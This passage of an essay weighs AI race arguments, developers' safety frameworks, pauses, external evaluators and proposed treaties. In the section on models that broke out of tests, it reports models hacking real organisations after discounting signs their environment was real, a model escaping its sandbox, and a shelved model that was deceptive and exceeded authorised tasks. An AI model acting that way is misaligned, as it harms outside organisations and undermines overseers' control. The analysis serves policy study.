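Amodei hopes for the top row, where the entrant's example makes its rivals safer too. Even without that effect, entering does more harm than good only if the rivals' risk grows by more than a third.

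The room shrinks quickly under less generous assumptions. With R for the risk without the entrant, p for its chance of leading and e for its own risk, the general limit is

r < (R − p × e) / (1 − p)

If competition raises the entrant's own risk from 10% to 15%, the limit falls to 23.3%. If its own risk stays at 10% but its chance of leading is only 10%, the limit is 21.1%. A small company therefore has to be almost certain that it isn't speeding anyone up.

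Founders have to estimate these numbers themselves, and they are hardly neutral about their own carefulness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups decide separately whether to go ahead, the least cautious group determines the outcome. If ten teams consider founding a careful AI company and nine conclude that they would do more harm than good, the tenth still enters, and it may well have made the biggest mistake.

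The calculation also compares entering only with doing nothing, but people who could found a leading AI company could probably do other useful things, such as advising governments or testing other companies' models. And even if entering cuts the total risk from 20% to 16%, the company would still help impose a 16% risk on people who never agreed to it.

### Are states in a prisoner's dilemma?

Governments have their own version of the replaceability argument, which is that if they hold back, their rivals won't. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind, then revise them in three steps. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state. The ranking of the numbers within each column matters much more than their exact values.

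| Outcome for the state | Racers' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the racers' view, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

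With the payoffs in the last column, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because 5 is better than 3. Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither state gains by breaking it alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race should race as well. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because racing makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control, misuse and a preventive war. They also point out that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability. They assign a lower value to racing alone as well, because a small lead may not let a state dominate others, and a rival that falls behind can steal models or sabotage data centres.

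These two changes don't make restraint stable in any useful sense. In the third column, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The argument needs the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint because of the benefits of cooperation. Someone who expects cooperation to fail won't accept that step. A more convincing reason for restraint is that a state racing alone could also lose control of what it builds, which would make racing alone worth less than 3 even without extra benefits from cooperation.

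#### How much trust does restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by granting their opponents' assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed and care most about survival. On these assumptions, other nuclear powers would have good reason to attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be terrible. Even if the state kept control, the few people running the system could use it to take over their own country.

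In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1 and being left behind is worth 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back too when

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

That is true whenever q is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections needn't be perfect, because even modest confidence in the rival is enough.

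But this result assumes that being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If a government expects being left behind to mean permanent subjection, and so values it at −20, it needs to be about 72% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Much of the disagreement about racing is over how bad being left behind would be, and a payoff table can't determine that.

#### What happens when catastrophe counts?

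*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states cut safety to the minimum. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a state that slows down to improve safety becomes less secure if its rival keeps going. The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, on the grounds that states feel the danger from a rival immediately and the danger from misaligned AI only later. That may describe how some officials think, but it means the model omits the main reason for restraint.

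Roussel and colleagues do include the cost of catastrophe, and measure it against the value of winning safely. Take two equally capable states in a race where the winner gets everything. With their 15% risk from racing and little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give two thresholds:

- If a catastrophe costs more than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, mutual restraint is stable.
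- If it costs more than about 8.9 times as much, a state should pause even while its rival races.

When second place is worth 30% as much as winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So anything that makes losing less bad, such as a believable promise to share the benefits, makes restraint easier.

Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, which would make pausing alone the sensible choice. Few governments are likely to reason that way, though. The model may also overstate how effective stopping is, because it ends as soon as one state succeeds, even though the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which a state that is well ahead pauses while the one behind races to overtake it, so the leader's caution doesn't guarantee that others will be cautious.

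States would also have to keep resisting the temptation to develop AI unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game in which the unsafe choice brings a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who always choose safety do better overall than two who never do.

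### What can racers say in reply?

A country can have reason to race without being stupid or greedy. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build.

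To change that decision, someone would have to bring the 20% below 10% or show that the outcomes aren't equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. His answer is harder to accept today because superintelligence might make a tyranny permanent.

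Rendall and colleagues discuss another argument for racing, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead for safety when safety mattered most. This has some merit, because a developer with a year's lead can test for longer than one with a week's. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on China not attacking first and on the US government choosing to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

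Racers are also right that agreements are hard to check. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check than limits on most weapons, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot and would look different from civilian AI. The second reason is weaker now, because the companies that hope to build superintelligence sell the models they make along the way. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

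These problems give governments a reason to keep up their own research and intelligence gathering. They are a weaker reason to sprint, because sprinting also makes a state's own systems more dangerous. Some forms of cooperation need little trust. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a similar reason to share what it learns about alignment.

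### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

Unlike predicting an asteroid's path, predicting an AI race can change the outcome, because the people who might race can hear the prediction.

With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a state should race if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back. Suppose two governments each put that chance at 40%, so both hold back. Then a mistaken intelligence report persuades one of them that the chance is only 30%, so it starts to race. The other government notices, loses confidence that its rival will hold back, and races too. A year later the report looks accurate, although it was wrong at first, because the government that acted on it provoked its rival into racing.

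Some evidence suggests that this could happen between the United States and China. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that the two countries weren't yet racing to build general AI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is trying to win such a race. President Trump, meanwhile, has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

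A secret Chinese project could exist without leaving public evidence, so American officials aren't foolish to worry about one. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when governments fear falling behind.

Similarly, a founder who starts an AI company because others are building AI becomes one of the "others" for the next founder. Each may be right that quitting alone wouldn't stop the rest, but advanced AI is "coming anyway" partly because so many founders act on that belief. Williams remarks that if Jim refused to shoot and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. A developer who says the same about its rivals has a stronger case, since competition can put it out of business, but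 it could still close.

None of this shows that a race would end if developers stopped believing that others will build AI anyway. Some developers want the money or the cures and would build AI whatever their rivals did. But a company that says it builds AI only because others will do so can publicly promise to stop if they verifiably stop too. If it is right that they never will, it will never have to act on that promise.

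## Have developers treated safety as a condition for going ahead?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules about when they would hold a model back, so outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct.

Developers have treated safety as a precondition for going ahead, as one consideration among others, and as something to fix after an accident, sometimes with the same model. Similarly, a driver might find a fault in his brakes and take the bus, drive anyway because he is late, or not test the brakes until he has hit a wall.

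### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy that names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have once a model gains them. It usually includes a promise not to go ahead without those safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features these policies share.

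OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

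The company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has an internal safety group that makes recommendations, but its leadership can reject them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It would test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and design the tests to give early warning. If a model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and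 consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic also wrote in its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

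This policy did constrain Anthropic at least once. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it put the next level of safeguards in place before releasing it. But eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated attempts by its own staff to steal the model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft would hardly affect this danger. That may be right, but a precondition constrains a company less if the company can relax it shortly before having to meet it.

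Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a narrower standard but still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

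The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

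Anthropic does still promise to delay in some cases:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

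Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic and its critics fear most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, so safety there has changed from a condition for going ahead to one factor in the decision.

#### Was it ever binding?

A personal post by someone at Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post admits that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up the ability to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

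The defence is accurate, since the 2023 text let the board change the policy. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he credits it for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

Anthropic has accepted a stronger duty to explain itself. Every three to six months, it must state in a public Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's independent trust must approve the report. At least 200 employees must see an unredacted copy. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to hide a large risk, but they don't stop it from taking one that it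 discloses.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version is about as strict, except that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

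If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

| Policy | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival is careless |
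|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk | No promise to delay in a close race |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No release above medium risk, no further development above high risk | No stated exception |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No release at High, no further development at Critical | May lower safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |

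Both companies' promises have become weaker where rivals press on. Anthropic's has weakened more, because OpenAI kept a general promise to halt.

OpenAI's exception makes some sense for misuse. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so a second one may add little danger. The exception makes much less sense for loss of control, because each company's model could escape separately. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%. A developer that used the exception to relax its safeguards against loss of control would be making the replaceability argument in a case where its own model adds to the total risk.

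### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2026, several companies' models broke into real organisations' systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and the models had internet access. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

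Other companies had the same problem. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report intrusions by Meta's and Google's models. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. OpenAI also had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

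A company acts responsibly when it tests whether its model can hack, but it should first make sure that the model can't escape. The developers had foreseen this danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed a model escaping during internal use among the risks to guard against. OpenAI's 2025 framework warned that a model able to bypass sandboxing could undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. So the companies had written down the right precondition but hadn't made sure that they met it.

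OpenAI's response was substantial. It paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* sets out plans to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a considerable amount for a company short of computing power, but OpenAI made these changes after the breach had already happened.

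By late September OpenAI wanted something closer to a precondition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence that aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it would be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as for a reactor.

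### Did OpenAI halt at its Critical threshold?

In early August, before the pause in frontier training, OpenAI had another reason to slow down. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and restricted testing (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*).

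Astra was on sale five weeks later. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on September 11, mentions the launch. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that its own tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the model.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The 2025 framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and adequate safeguards might well have been ready by September. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, and so still setting the standard, when it already had a model that might have reached Critical.

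OpenAI took its own warnings seriously enough to delay Astra. But safety was a precondition only if OpenAI would have held the model back even if the new safeguards had taken a year instead of a month, and we can't tell that from the August pause.

Siddiqui also reports that Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. A developer can have business reasons to slow down, so a pause isn't always evidence that the company puts safety first.

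### The model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

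This is the clearest case of a developer treating safety as a precondition. OpenAI withheld a model that failed to meet its standard, even though rivals were releasing theirs. A company that treated safety as just one consideration among several could easily have decided that a somewhat deceptive model was still worth selling.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so OpenAI's customers waited only a few weeks for a replacement. The short wait doesn't count against the decision, because a safety condition requires a delay only until the problem is fixed. A more serious limitation is that the condition applied to release and not to training. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, and a model can escape before it is released, as one had that summer.

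OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, which is an improvement on checking a model only before customers get it.

### Are the models safe, or just not capable enough?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

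METR examined this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

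Developers have gone ahead with models that were judged safe mainly because they lacked dangerous capabilities. This hasn't led to disaster yet, but that judgment will stop being valid as models become more capable, and nobody can be sure when.

In Anthropic's case it may expire soon. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of this speedup. It also said Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

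On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. It deserves some credit for not waiting until the acceleration was undeniable. But meeting the threshold no longer has the same consequences. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop training a model that was close to the next safety level until the safeguards for that level were ready. Under the current policy, it must pursue a list of security and monitoring projects and submit any heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review, but it can keep training in the meantime.

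Anthropic went ahead while METR considered its evidence of alignment inadequate. On the evidence METR saw, this was probably not very dangerous at the time. But it means Anthropic treated safety as one consideration among others rather than a precondition, because a developer that had to prove safety first would have needed better evidence.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, in the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI had paused in August to fix something that had gone wrong.

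Using his forecasting group's model, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic loses little time overall because its other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

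This is a fair objection to anyone who presents the delay as a slowdown of AI. It is less damaging if the purpose is to have better security before training starts, because Anthropic could make up the lost time later and still have the better security. The more important question is whether it would postpone the training again if the security work weren't finished in January. "At least six weeks" leaves that possibility open, but a minimum delay is a weaker precondition than a requirement to finish the security work.

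Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is a precondition in form, although Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic continues the practice. He estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. However, the wait ends after 14 days whatever testers have found, so it gives them time to test but does not by itself make the model's use in research depend on their results.

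### Who checks?

Almost everything so far depends on companies judging their own models. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are meant to change that. Outside access seems to matter, since METR reached some of its criticisms only after seeing evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. But for METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

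OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will do quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.
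- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

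Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo Research, for instance, can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

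OpenAI could withhold a good deal under these terms, but Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. This right is valuable because a company that refuses too often will look as though it has something to hide. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

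OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is standard practice for security flaws, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Delaying publication would be harder to defend if the finding were that the company should never have trained the model.

On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The White House set that deadline and a second one, a month later, on January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. The commitments behind both deadlines are voluntary.

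Evaluators and auditors can make safety a precondition only if a company has to stop when they find a serious problem. At present, companies decide for themselves whether to act on a bad report. Evaluators and auditors can embarrass them, which may be enough when the problem costs little to fix. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company from training or releasing a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

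## Would it be wrong to pause or stop?

Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a dangerous model, but he opposes a pause. Others want governments to stop the whole industry, either for a few years or permanently. These policies would delay different benefits for different lengths of time, so an argument against one may not work against another.

### Slow down, pull over or sell the car

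Suppose Tom is driving Ana to hospital in thick fog. He could slow down, which is like pacing AI development, or pull over until he can see the road again, which is like a pause with stated conditions for ending it. He could also go through town to avoid the cliff road, which is like banning only superintelligence, or sell the car and never drive again, which is like a permanent halt.

| Policy | What stops | When it ends | What people give up |
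|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing, but progress slows | When safety work has caught up | Some months or years of each new benefit |
| Conditional pause | Development of more capable AI | When developers meet the conditions | All the benefits of better AI until then |
| Ban on superintelligence alone | Work towards AI far beyond human ability | Perhaps never | Whatever weaker AI can't deliver, possibly including a cure for ageing |
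| Permanent halt | Development of more capable AI | Never | Everything that today's models can't do |

Pacing sacrifices the least but may also gain little time. Amodei proposes a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

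Stricter pacing might work better than a pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause is a poor way to gain time during the stages of development that matter most. It recommends layered limits on the computing power developers use for AI research and a tax on deploying highly capable systems.

A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice little if weaker systems could provide most of the benefits. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) expects advanced AI to save lives but thinks specialised systems could do so too. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

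However, a ban on superintelligence is hard to keep narrow. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so lawmakers have to forbid some of the steps towards it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would also outlaw any system with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's main objection is the title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill hasn't become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

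### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most drastic case for stopping. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

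Their treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. So they don't appear to think building superintelligence is wrong in itself.

Few experts are as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares, but the case for stopping doesn't depend on certainty. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

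That comparison leaves out the benefits, which could make even a 10% risk worth taking. To show that this risk is too high for humanity, Scher and colleagues need another reason, such as the interests of future people, the lack of consent, or evidence that waiting would lower the risk.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, objects that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. That is a good question to ask before claiming to speak for them. The supplement also recommends that people sign up for brain preservation, which is a much weaker answer, since nobody has revived a preserved brain.

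#### Why not wait for clearer evidence?

Developers can't reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. If governments wait for proof of danger, a dangerous model may already exist by the time they get it. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains new ones, which would be more intrusive than controlling training alone.

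It may already be too late to avoid this for hacking, because Astra is on sale and may have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. A treaty signed today might therefore have to restrict some existing models, which the 2025 draft mostly leaves alone.

Some people admit that humanity might survive only by restraining AI, but oppose restraint anyway. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that in those scenarios their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning developing the ability to restrain AI if the evidence gets worse, even if nobody needs to stop yet.

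In principle, it is hard to deny that even people who expect AI development to go well should want a way to pause it. But the means of pausing it include inspectors and international agencies, which could do harm of their own.

### What would the draft treaty prohibit?

A treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 shows how AI development might be slowed or stopped. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces the rules worldwide. Besides limiting new training runs, the treaty would ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Above 10^22 operations, developers could use only training methods on an approved list.

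Inspectors can't enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing AI chips using sales records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities.

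The 16-chip limit is meant to make cheating slow. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They could reach the lower training threshold, 10^22 operations, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what nearly 4,000 do today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though its drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

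Proponents of the research ban think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, and whistleblowers could report secret projects. Enforcing the ban still looks like the weakest part of the plan, because satellites can spot large data centres but not new ideas, and AI now does a growing share of the research.

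The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules. If those failed, it could disrupt the country's project by other means, presumably including sabotage or force.

The restrictions could end once alignment researchers had solved problems for years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The proposal is therefore a very long conditional pause. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for one that lasts decades.

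They also admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and hurting financial markets, and that the United States would lose its lead. They suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages, because governments aren't yet willing to sign the treaty.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for the same reasons he gives for building it: the threat from authoritarian states, AI's benefits, and his belief that safe AI is possible.

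His worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to democracies pausing alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that also binds China, if inspectors can verify it. The benefits of AI count heavily against a permanent halt but much less against a one-year pause. And if people can build AI safely but haven't yet learned how, that is a reason to expect a pause to end rather than to avoid one.

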